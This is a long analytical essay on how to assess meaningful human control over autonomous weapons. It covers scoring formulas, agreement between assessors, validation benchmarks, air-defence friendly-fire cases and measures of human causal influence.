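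The law works in much the same way. An attack aimed at civilians is unlawful even if the attackers chose their munitions carefully. In practice, some points may also be too easy to earn. If an index includes training records, a ministry can raise a weapon's score by improving the paperwork, without giving operators enough time to press the stop button.

A defender of trade-offs could reply that the commander who installed the border gun made a decision about it. That reply is reasonable for the first night but weak for an attack six months later. Article 36 reads the law as requiring a new judgment for that attack, because the commander knew nothing about this column.

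### The case for trade-offs

Horowitz and Scharre's point about the thrown rock applies to any strict list of necessary conditions. Such a list can exclude weapons that hardly anyone considers uncontrolled, and it prevents a commander from replacing one safeguard with another that works just as well.

The anti-radar munition with a jammed link, from the discussion of the SIPRI–ICRC framework, shows how such a replacement could work. While the link was up, the munition could search 100 square kilometres for two hours, with an operator watching through its camera. Let *q* be the share of arriving civilians whom the operator notices in time to call off a strike. The expected number of civilians who arrive unnoticed is then:

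missed arrivals = arrival rate × area × time × (1 − q)

If the operator notices 80% of arrivals, as many go unnoticed in the supervised search as in an unsupervised search of 40 square kilometre-hours. The crew in the example cut the search to about 3.3 square kilometre-hours, which more than makes up for losing the camera. If the operator would have noticed 99%, the equivalent unsupervised search is only 2 square kilometre-hours, so the crew's limits would be too loose. The comparison doesn't depend on the arrival rate, provided it is the same in both areas.

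The calculation gives a reason for a particular rate of exchange between supervision and the size of the search, though it cannot show that the original risk was acceptable. The weights in an index usually lack such a reason. The calculation works because supervision and a smaller search both reduce the number of civilians whom nobody has taken into account. There is no similar calculation for the border gun, because no number of successful tests is equivalent to a decision.

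### Means and ends

This suggests the two sides are partly talking about different things. *Two-Level Theories and Fuzzy Sets* (Goertz and Mahoney, 2004) describes theories in which some conditions are necessary but each can be met in several ways. One example, simplified from Elinor Ostrom's work, is an institution that manages a shared resource. It functions only if someone monitors the users and someone punishes rule-breakers. The members can do the monitoring themselves or pay someone to do it, but even superb monitoring can't make up for a lack of punishment.

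Human control over weapons seems to have the same structure. The ends are the two things that Boulanin and colleagues require of users, reasonable certainty about effects and judgment in each attack. The means are limits on the weapon, control of the setting, and supervision. As a formula:

control = min(certainty, judgment)

certainty = min(1, limits + setting + supervision)

Because the sum is capped at 1, adding safeguards eventually stops helping. Goertz and Mahoney use this kind of capped sum for concepts that require any *m* out of *n* features. Applying an *m*-of-*n* rule directly to human control would be dangerous, because a weapon that met four out of five conditions could pass even if the missing condition was a human decision.

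Suppose that, with the link working, limits contribute 0.3 to certainty, the setting 0.2 and supervision 0.4, for a total of 0.9. If jamming cuts the link, supervision contributes nothing, but tighter limits that contribute 0.7 keep certainty at 0.9. If the commander considered this attack carefully and scores 0.8 for judgment, control is 0.8 with or without the link. If the commander launched out of habit and scores 0.1, control is 0.1, and tighter limits on area or time cannot raise it. An assessor who follows Article 36 would add accountability as a third term in the first formula.

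The sum is a simplification because the means interact. For example, a supervisor contributes little if the weapon is too complex to follow. Where possible, an assessor should estimate certainty for the whole combination, for instance by running trials with the limits, setting and crew that the commander plans to use.

Confusing the two levels produces bad arguments. In Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, as Goertz and Mahoney reconstruct it, a revolution requires both a breakdown of the state and a peasant revolt, but any of several pressures can cause the breakdown. The sociologist Michael Burawoy criticised Skocpol for not showing that particular pressures were necessary, but Goertz and Mahoney reply that her theory did not require them to be necessary. Similarly, a Brimstone missile that works well over a recently checked desert is a counterexample to the rule that every weapon needs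 an off-switch, but not to the rule that users must be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects.

### Three hard cases

A ship's gun that has one second to stop a fast missile fails any sensible threshold for human intervention, whether it is in the open ocean or a crowded harbour. An average can instead pass the gun in both places. Suppose it scores 0.9 each for target limits, testing and crew training, and 0.1 for intervention. If its surroundings score 0.9 in an empty ocean and 0.1 in a crowded harbour, its averages are 0.74 and 0.58, so a pass mark of 0.55 would allow both. Scoring the ends that the conditions serve separates the two cases. In the ocean, empty airspace and tight limits give the crew the certainty that supervision cannot, but nothing gives them that certainty in the harbour.

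It is harder to make up for a lack of supervision when a gun fires on soldiers in a trench. The commander can restrict the gun to that trench, switch it on for one minute and make sure there are no civilians nearby, but a soldier may still surrender during that minute, and only a supervisor could then stop the gun from firing on him. Boulanin and colleagues therefore expect weapons aimed at people to need supervision, whereas for the ship's gun it is one means of control among several. Any list of necessary means has to depend on the type of target.

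The border gun would be much easier to accept if it could arm itself only within an hour of a commander's last check. The time limit makes the gun's effects more predictable and keeps the commander's decision recent. It can count towards both without being double counted, because the formula takes the lower of the two values rather than adding them. More testing would improve only certainty.

This reasoning assumes that human judgment matters for its own sake. Some people value human control only because it prevents unlawful harm. They could accept the original border gun if it struck fewer wrong targets than a human crew would, and they would do better to estimate the expected harm directly than to take the lower of two scores. States that think the law regulates only the effects of an attack are close to this view. A government that adopts a weighted index in which test results can outweigh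 a missing decision has in effect accepted it, perhaps without realizing it.

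## Would two assessors give the same score?

Every scoring rule relies on an assessor's scores, and a second assessor might assign different ones. Scoring is reliable to the degree that independent assessors give the same weapon the same score. If reliability is low, the verdict depends on who examined the weapon, and a government that wants its weapon to pass can look for an assessor who will pass it.

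### Why 80% agreement can be mediocre

The percentage of weapons on which two assessors agree overstates reliability, because assessors who pass most weapons will often agree by chance. Two assessors who each passed 90% of weapons at random would agree on about 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

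A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two assessors judge 20 weapons, with these results:

| | Second assessor passes it | Second assessor fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **First assessor passes it** | 12 | 2 |
| **First assessor fails it** | 2 | 4 |

1. They agree on 16 of the 20 weapons, so observed agreement is 80%.
2. Each passes 14 weapons, or 70%, and fails 30%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a weapon 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both would fail it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 58%.
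3. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

The assessors achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. *Recommendations for diabetic macular edema management*, a medical study, uses a common scale on which a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". But *Computer-Assisted Interpretation of the EEG Background Pattern*, another medical study, points out that there is no universally accepted rule for interpreting kappa. The estimate is also very rough because it is based on only 20 weapons. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.1 to 0.9.

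Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly everything passes. If both assessors pass 16 weapons and split on the other four, two each way, they still agree 80% of the time. But chance agreement is now 82%, so kappa is slightly below zero. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports a milder case, in which two people judged 120 episodes of AI agents at work. On one question, a meeting about the criteria raised their agreement from 65% to 74%, yet kappa was only 0.31, because both answered "yes" at least 69% of the time. Gwet's AC1, a statistic less sensitive to lopsided answers, was 0.60.

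Statisticians call this a paradox, but for weapons the low figure may be a useful warning. In the example with 16 joint passes, each assessor failed two weapons, and they never failed the same one. A review is meant to catch the weapons that should fail, and these two assessors disagree about which those are.

### What researchers have tested

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether independent assessors agree when they apply human control criteria to the same weapon. They might not, since *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) found that scholars disagree about whether existing autonomous weapons meet the human control requirements in the US directive. Stumborg and colleagues sent their 565 questions to specialists in the Department of Defense for checking, but that tests whether the list is complete, not whether two people would answer the questions the same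 way.

The nearest published test concerns software. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, had three researchers score ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for AI agents. They read the code without running it, and chose one of three levels for each of five attributes. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two assessors, was 0.64 overall but varied a lot:

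| Attribute | Kappa |
|---|---|
| How the agents' interactions are arranged | 0.67 |
| How the human is kept in the loop | 0.65 |
| The environment the software can reach | 0.60 |
| Whether a user can observe what it is doing | 0.47 |
| What actions it can take | 0.30 |

Ten applications are too few for precise figures, but the order makes sense. AutoGen's setting for human input has three values, "always", "terminate" and "never", so the researchers could mostly look up the answer. For observability, they had to decide whether a log helps only developers or also helps users understand what is going on. Weapon assessors would probably agree much more on whether a console has a stop button than on whether its display lets the operator know when to press it.

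Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 52 AI experts how much human involvement various office tasks need, on a five-level scale from none to continuous. At least two experts rated each task. Their agreement was 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works with ordered scales and any number of assessors. This figure probably overstates their agreement, because the researchers added further reviews to keep each task's ratings close together.

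Assessors who disagree are often only one level apart. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18 and were within one level on 29. Kappa can include partial credit for near misses, and it came to 0.58 ("moderate") or 0.73 ("substantial") depending on how that credit was calculated. Partial credit suits an index, but if a weapon must meet every criterion, a difference of one level can decide whether it passes.

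Many classification studies don't test agreement. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) placed 49 surgical robots on a scale of autonomy, 42 of them at the lowest level for a robot. One researcher screened the records, and the study gives no agreement figure. A second reader might well have reached the same result, but the study provides no way to tell.

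### Why assessors would disagree

Some disagreement comes from vague words such as "timely" and "sufficient", which leave each assessor to set their own standard. Better definitions can greatly reduce it. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), three people judged whether 75 items met criteria drawn from European and American regulations, and 38 items were contested. The researchers then spelled out when each duty applies and what it requires, and the same people judged 35 of the contested items again. This time, kappa for the three pairs of judges was between 0.73 and 0.91. The judges were co-authors and had seen the items before, so outsiders would probably agree somewhat less.

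For weapons, a definition of "time to intervene" would have to state when the clock starts. The two reviewers who got 30 and 22 seconds for the ship's gun could then settle their difference without new information about the gun.

Missing facts are harder to deal with. Watts and Bode relied on public sources that sometimes contradict each other. They had not seen the air defence systems in their catalogue tested or operated, and did not know the rules of engagement that crews follow. They describe the entries in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* as indicative rather than definite.

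An experiment with AI judges suggests that scores depend heavily on which evidence the judges see. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 30 AI agents on an eight-level scale of engineering quality. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 ratings stayed the same. When the researchers changed which evidence the models saw, only 11 of 22 did. The models came from one family and may agree more than people would, but the contrast is large. If human assessors behave similarly, giving them all the same evidence would improve agreement more than choosing them carefully.

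Assessors also need a common way of recording what they don't know. The Harpy brochure mentions no way of calling the weapon back, so one assessor might score the ability to intervene as zero while another leaves it blank. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which records features such as emergency stops in 30 AI products, separates "None found", meaning no public information, from "None", meaning confirmed absence. Its researchers invited the developers to comment, but only four of the 30 replied with anything substantive. Arms manufacturers would presumably be no more forthcoming.

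Two assessors with the same facts may still have different uses in mind, such as a Harpy over the desert and a Harpy over a city. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that nobody can properly assess even a weapon's reliability without considering who is using it and in what context. Assessors may also judge different people. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a hypothetical strike that kills six noncombatants, after which the public asks only whether the operator had control. The article argues for also examining the designers and the planner who authorised the weapon for that area. An assessor who looks at the operator could fail the strike, while one who looks at the planner could pass it. A form that specifies the use and names the people to be assessed would remove most of this disagreement.

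Even after all these repairs, assessors would still hold different values. The best evidence comes from research on a related question, how many civilian deaths are proportionate to a military gain. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) put this question to experts in the law and ethics of war, military officers and lay people. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, 289 academics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens each considered two wartime scenarios. The experts and officers understood the rule in the abstract and responded to the relevant facts, but their answers did not converge to a reasonable degree. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts'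 ability to give practical guidance.

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics on targeted killings, found that their views on proportionality responded to relevant facts. Giving assessors the same data should therefore narrow the range of their answers, but not eliminate disagreement. In SIPRI's 2024 exercise, experts who considered the same hypothetical weapon split evenly over whether it could search for soldiers in trenches.

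Criteria for control may escape part of this problem. An assessor doesn't have to decide how many deaths are acceptable, only whether the commander was in a position to decide that. Amichai Cohen, who directs the Israel Democracy Institute's national security programme, drew a similar lesson from the proportionality study and wanted to focus on the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards, since nobody agrees on the acceptable number of deaths. But setting a threshold for control still requires a value judgement, such as how likely a soldier's surrender must be before a weapon needs a live supervisor.

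| Cause of disagreement | What would reduce it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Vague words | Definitions with a threshold and a way of measuring it; training with worked examples | Cases close to the threshold |
| Missing or secret facts | Shared test data and mission records; a separate code for "unknown" | Whatever states refuse to share |
| Different assumed uses | A fixed description of the place, the mode, the crew and the people to be assessed | Doubt about whether crews really use the weapon that way |
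| Different values | A threshold that states negotiate | Disagreement about whether it is the right one |

Training helps mainly with the first of these causes, because it can teach assessors to apply a definition the same way. It doesn't give them access to a secret target profile, and it may hide a difference in values if they learn to give the instructor's answer.

The relative size of the four causes is unknown for weapons. Stumborg and colleagues declined to rank their questions by importance because they thought a ranking would be too subjective and would change with the scenario. That was sensible for a checklist, but it leaves each office to decide which questions matter.

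### A study that could settle it

A test would not need secret data or much money. The organisers could write 60 descriptions, covering 20 weapons in three uses each. Each description would give the target profile, the area, the running time, the surroundings, the crew's information and the means of stopping the weapon. About half should be likely to pass, to avoid lopsided results, and only a few should be obvious, such as an unmarked minefield. Invented weapons modelled on real ones would let officials take part without discussing their own arsenals.

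Eight states could each send a lawyer, an engineer and an officer. Some states should favour a treaty and others oppose one. For each description, the 24 assessors would score every criterion and give a verdict, working alone and without seeing the others' answers. At 20 minutes per description, this would take each assessor about 20 hours.

Two variations would help to separate the causes of disagreement. Half the assessors, chosen at random within each profession, would get the criteria in diplomatic language such as "timely", and the other half would get definitions with numbers. For a dozen further weapons, all assessors would first see only the kind of information found in a brochure, and later the full facts. If agreement rose sharply with the numbers, states would know that wording was the main problem, but if it barely changed, they would have to look at the assessors' values.

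The assessors would then discuss their scores in mixed groups and score the same descriptions again, alone. Agreement would almost certainly rise, but perhaps only because they remembered the discussion or deferred to a senior officer. They should also score 20 new descriptions that nobody has discussed. If agreement is higher on those as well, the assessors have learned something from the discussion that they can apply to new cases.

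The analysis could follow *CRAB-H* (2026), a proposal for certifying autonomous systems in healthcare. It rules out weighted Cohen's kappa as the main measure when there are more than two assessors. Where scores may be lopsided, it requires Krippendorff's alpha, along with the raw agreement tables and the number of times each assessor gave each score. Readers could then see whether a low alpha reflects real confusion among the assessors or the fact that nearly all the weapons passed.

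A reasonable standard would be an alpha of at least 0.8 for the verdict, before any discussion, among the assessors who had the numerical definitions. If half the weapons pass, that means two randomly chosen assessors agree about 90% of the time. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommended 0.667 as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. Under the same assumption, that means the two assessors disagree on about one weapon in six. A criterion with an alpha below 0.667 shouldn't decide whether a weapon passes. The organisers should also report the results by state, because an overall alpha of 0.8 could hide one delegation that passes nearly everything.

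Even an alpha of 1 would not show that the scores were right. If every assessor relied on Brimstone's data sheet, they could all make the same mistake about whether a crew can call the missile off. Tighter definitions can make this worse, because assessors will agree almost perfectly on whether a weapon has an off-switch, and organisers who care only about agreement will be tempted to ask that instead of whether anyone could use the switch in time.

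The organisers could guard against assessors agreeing on a wrong score by including a few cases whose outcome they already know. One might be a Patriot battery from 2003, with identifying details removed, that shot down a friendly aircraft despite having a fully trained crew, approved procedures and a working veto. If all 24 assessors passed it, they would be in complete agreement on the wrong score.

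## Does passing the criteria show real control?

Anyone who calls the assessors' verdict on that Patriot battery wrong is relying on some idea of control other than the criteria themselves. A score is valid to the degree that it reflects the control people actually had. An engineer can check a thermometer against a better thermometer, but nobody has a better instrument for human control. A researcher who wants to test the criteria has to choose a benchmark first, and there are at least three:

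- **Ability to obey the law.** People control a weapon if they can keep its attacks within the law of armed conflict.
- **Moral responsibility.** People control a weapon if it is fair to hold one of them responsible for what it does. Tracking and tracing are the most developed version of this benchmark.
- **Causal influence.** People control a weapon if the outcome depends on what they do.

In the earlier example, the original Harpy over the desert passes the legal test because the commander can foresee every likely strike. It also passes the moral responsibility test if the commander understands the munition and accepts the consequences. But once the Harpy is in the air, nobody can affect which radar it hits or whether it strikes at all. An assessor who counts only human influence over the strike itself would fail it, while one who also counts the choice of area and target profile would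 pass it.

### Is setting the limits enough?

Nathan Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that setting a weapon's limits beforehand can be enough for control. Wood compares the weapon to an office thermostat that its owner can adjust only in the morning. If a colleague with a medical condition visits in the afternoon and falls ill in the cold room, the owner has used their control carelessly but has not lost it.

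A weapon's user can limit what it does, starting with the choice of munition. A munition that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot reach a city fifty miles away. The user can also rule out some outcomes by choosing the place, the hour, the target profile and how confident the software must be before the weapon strikes. Wood calls a weapon "will-extending" if its user is competent enough to foresee reasonably well what it will do and to narrow the possibilities further. The argument does not cover weapons that keep learning in the field.

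One of Wood's examples weakens the argument. Wood holds that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over it and is using it with gross negligence. But the blind shooter cannot foresee where the bullet will land, and elsewhere in the article Wood requires that foresight of a competent user. If blind firing counts as controlled, control hardly protects the people below. The competence requirement is the more useful part of the argument, and an examiner can test it.

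In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Brennan Deveraux (2026) argues that people are "always in control" of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. The monograph gives Deveraux's own view, not US policy. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to redefine the loop to cover everything from design to use, so that no weapon could ever be outside human control.

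Deveraux's definition is useless to an assessor because no weapon can fail it. Even a minefield that soldiers laid forty years ago and forgot would pass, because people designed the mines and chose the field. Deveraux's practical proposals are much better, because a commander can fail to meet them. They include certified operators and a planning checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and the longest time a weapon may run without human contact. Senior headquarters would approve weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, and brigades or battalions could approve less controversial ones. However, a commander who ignored the whole checklist would still be in control under Deveraux's definition.

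In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Elke Schwarz rejects the assumption that a weapon is a neutral tool that carries out what its user has already decided. People reason slowly and deliberately about hard choices, and quickly and automatically about routine ones. Working with a fast computer encourages automatic reasoning, which tends to overlook doubts and missing evidence. The software may also sort objects in a way its operator would never guess. Schwarz cites a neural network that distinguished wolves from dogs by looking for snow in the background.

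The US Army's ATLAS programme, for example, uses software to give a tank crew a list of "objects of interest". The crew chooses from the list, but the software has already directed their attention to some objects and away from others. Schwarz concludes that such systems leave less room for moral judgment even when a person gives the final order.

Wood agrees with much of this. A person who sees the machine's recommendation first is likely to judge everything afterwards in its light, and Wood calls systems that lead to this deference "will-offloading". On this view, a person can have control over a munition that nobody can recall, but lose control of a system while still ordering every strike. Wood and Schwarz disagree less than they seem to, because Schwarz writes mainly about systems that keep a person in the chain and Wood mainly about weapons that operate on their own. Schwarz's argument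 applies less to a commander who spends two days planning a Harpy strike, unless planning software suggested the area.

### Air defence crews who were formally in charge

The best evidence that weapons can pass the criteria without being under real control comes from systems that many people in the debate considered unproblematic. In 2020 the campaign Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to be under meaningful human control, because they operate within tight limits, fire at munitions and let a person override them. Bode and Watts (2021) disagreed in *Meaning-less Human Control*, drawing on their catalogue of 28 air defence systems and case studies of five aircraft that such systems had shot down by mistake.

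| Aircraft | Air defence system | Deaths | What the operators lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis, on the USS Vincennes | 290 | A correct reading of the airliner's altitude |
| British Tornado and American F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot | 3 | Knowledge of when the system misclassified aircraft |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Buk | 298 | The radar and command vehicles that normally support the launcher |
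| Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020 | Tor-M1 | 176 | Contact with superiors, and more than about ten seconds to interpret the radar |

Bode and Watts concluded that human control had become "effectively meaningless" in some situations. Automation had turned operators from active controllers into supervisors, whose job was both minimal and impossibly complex, because they have little to do until something goes wrong and then must recognise the machine's mistake within seconds. Several of the short-range systems in the catalogue reportedly take only about six seconds from detecting a target to firing on it in automatic mode. At that speed, requiring a person to approve each attack gives them, in practice, only a brief chance to veto it.

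Control is nominal when a person is formally in charge but lacks the time, understanding or power to affect the outcome. Boulanin and colleagues warned in the SIPRI–ICRC study that approval could become a rubber stamp. A checklist that records only whether someone has to approve the attack cannot detect nominal control. Bode and Watts wanted the law to require that operators understand the system and the situation and can scrutinise the machine's choice before the weapon fires.

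The army knew about the Patriot's weaknesses. The system had performed poorly at identifying friendly aircraft in many training exercises, and officials kept promising that a software fix was close. A day after the Tornado's loss, another battery locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired on it and destroyed it. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that campaign (18%) hit friendly aircraft, although with so few engagements the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 50%.

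The study is good evidence that false passes happen, but it can't show how often. Bode and Watts chose these cases because they had ended badly, and they had no matching set of engagements in which a crew caught the machine's mistake. It is also unclear from the public record whether the Tor-M1 was in manual or automatic mode, and how much control the Buk's crew had.

The Vincennes's shooting down of an airliner shows that a bad outcome does not prove a lack of control. The ship's captain fired about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. The Aegis combat system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a navy aircraft landing on a carrier. This may be why the captain heard that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. But the captain of the frigate USS Sides, which had no Aegis but was receiving the same radar data through a link, held fire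 because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

The Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that a correct decision was possible with the data available. A different order from the captain of the Vincennes would have saved 290 people, so he had great causal influence, and an assessor would be right to pass the ship on that benchmark. A pass on the ability to obey the law looks much more doubtful, because the captain was relying on false information about the aircraft.

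### Measuring a person's influence

Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to measure causal influence directly in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They distinguish the duties an organisation gives a person from that person's actual contribution to the outcome. They estimate the contribution from how well someone could predict the person's choices from the machine's conclusions alone.

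Let *Y* be the machine's classification of an object, as a target or not, and let *X* be the operator's choice to attack or hold fire. Entropy, written H, is a standard measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The human share is the fraction of the uncertainty about the operator's choice that remains once the machine's classification is known:

human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Suppose a machine labels half the objects it detects as targets and the other half as non-targets, and the operator follows either label 95% of the time.

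1. The operator attacks half the objects, so H(X) is 1 bit.
2. Once the label is known, the operator's choice is 95% certain. The remaining uncertainty is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits.
3. The human share is 0.29 / 1, or 29%.

If the operator follows the label 99% of the time, the share falls to 8%. At 100% it is zero, even though a person has formally made every decision. In this model, requiring the operator to approve each attack gives the same result as only allowing a veto, because the operator makes the final decision either way.

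The result depends heavily on how an assessor measures causal influence. Douer and Meyer describe another measure, from research on groups, that scores each person 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made a difference. If no strike can happen without the operator's approval, N is zero and the operator scores 1. The operator who agrees with the machine 99% of the time therefore has full influence on this measure and 8% on Douer and Meyer's own. They prefer theirs because it averages over many possible events, whereas the other is applied to a single known event after the fact.

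Their measure also gives odd results. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would get a human share of 100%, and one who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended would get zero. This is because the share measures independence from the machine, not good judgment. An assessor also has to include objects that the machine rejected. If the sample contained only targets the machine proposed, the machine's label would never vary, so an operator who vetoed one in a hundred would score 100%.

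A low share does not mean the operator is lazy or badly trained. Suppose half of all objects are targets, the machine classifies 95% of them correctly, and the operator, using separate information, gets 70% right. If the machine labels an object a target and the operator disagrees, there is still about an 89% chance that it is one. If striking the wrong object is only as bad as missing a target, the operator should therefore always follow the machine, which gives a share of zero. If it is ten times as bad, the same operator with the same machine should hold fire whenever the two disagree, and the share rises to about 49%.

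Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in two laboratory experiments. Participants sorted items into two categories with help from automated systems of differing ability. The researchers compared the share the model predicted with the share they calculated from participants' choices, and with how much participants thought they had contributed. The predictions correlated strongly with both. This suggests that crews' own ratings might be an easy way to estimate nominal control, at least when crews have no reason to exaggerate their role.

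The model systematically underestimated human influence in one situation, when participants who were poor at the task had a much better system to help them. They relied on the system less than they should have, and their extra influence led to worse choices. An army that simply tried to increase its operators' share of influence could therefore end up striking more wrong targets.

### From the laboratory to combat

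In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested who is likely to defer to a machine by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most.

If soldiers behave similarly, a short course might lead a crew to trust the system without teaching them enough to doubt it. The experiment does not prove this, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew instead of teaching some of them more. The findings are still a good reason to test crews with planted false alarms after a course.

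Volunteers in experiments like these do not fear for their lives, and their mistakes kill nobody. They work for a short time on what they know is a test, while an air defence crew may watch a quiet screen for weeks. Douer and Meyer's model also assumes that the operator knows how good the machine is and that conditions stay stable, but in war the enemy tries to change them. The model leaves out time pressure, although an operator may have six seconds to decide.

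It is hard to predict which way these differences would push the results. Fear might make a crew defer to the machine more, or make them fire before it has finished classifying the object. A junior operator may also hesitate to overrule a system that a general has praised. The laboratory evidence shows that a person can hold the final decision and contribute almost nothing to it, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in combat.

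### Weapons that fail but may be under control

A weapon can also fail the criteria even though it is under real control. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that nobody supervises after launch. Its radar, microphones and ground-vibration sensors can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander could keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when tanks may be moving but farmers are unlikely to be driving. A checklist that requires live supervision would fail this weapon even if the commander had chosen the place and time well.

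Whether the failure is false depends on how well the limits work. Farmers sometimes harvest at night, so the commander would need local information as well as a clock. Extra sensors may also help less than they seem to. Suppose each of the three sensors misidentifies a bulldozer as a tank 20% of the time. If these mistakes were independent, requiring all three to agree would cut the rate to 0.8%. But a bulldozer is loud and heavy, so if the microphones misidentify one, the vibration sensors probably will too, and the real rate could be much closer to 20%.

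Wood would also let users switch off a sensor that works badly in local conditions, such as the vibration sensor on soft ground. This is sensible for finding tanks, but it changes the target profile the reviewers approved. Even if the sensors made mistakes independently, using two instead of three would raise the error rate from 0.8% to 4%. A review would have to cover every combination of sensors the crew may use.

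The result here also depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark is the ability to obey the law, a well-limited anti-tank weapon on an empty plain could reasonably pass. But Schwarz stresses that a person can feel pity for an enemy and spare someone the rules would allow them to kill. No limit on area or time preserves that possibility for the crew inside the tank. For anyone who thinks that possibility matters morally, the weapon's failure on the checklist was the correct result.

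Stricter supervision can also stop a weapon from doing its job. After the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, Patriot crews had to get specific permission from the air force before each engagement. According to Bode and Watts, this took Patriot "out of the fight" against ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for crews to get permission. The rule may well have protected pilots, but it left the people the batteries were defending more exposed.

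### What a validation study would have to compare

A validation study would compare scores on the criteria with what people could do in practice. Assessors would first score a range of weapons in particular uses, without knowing the outcomes. Crews would then carry out those uses in simulators and exercises where the organisers had planted mistakes, such as software labelling an airliner as a missile. Some mistakes would appear hours into a shift, while a link was jammed or a superior was demanding a quick result.

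The organisers would have to measure each benchmark separately:

- **Ability to obey the law:** the share of planted mistakes that led to no unlawful strike, whether the operator stopped the attack or a limit set beforehand prevented it.
- **Moral responsibility:** whether the commander could say before launch what the weapon might hit, and whether a named person understood the risk and accepted it.
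- **Causal influence:** how much the results changed when the machine ran alone.

The organisers should count operators' vetoes of correct and mistaken engagements separately, as in the false-alarm tests described earlier. To test Schwarz's argument, half the crews could judge the raw sensor data before seeing the machine's label, while the other half saw the label first. If the crews who saw the label first caught far fewer mistakes, the criteria would need to cover the order in which the display shows information.

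The scores and results could then go into a separate table for each benchmark, because the criteria might predict lawful results well but causal influence badly, and a single figure for validity would not show this difference. Each table would count false passes, where a use met the criteria but people lacked control, and false failures, where a use missed a criterion but control was good. The study would also need many cases. If 30 uses passed and people had control in all of them, the true rate of false passes could still be almost 10%.

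Exercises cannot reproduce the fear and confusion of combat, so the researchers would also need records from real operations. Deveraux proposes a database of mishaps like the one the American armed forces keep for aviation. It would provide many more cases than the five Bode and Watts could study, but a database of mishaps alone would have the same bias. Units would also have to record engagements that a crew stopped in time and those in which nothing went wrong.
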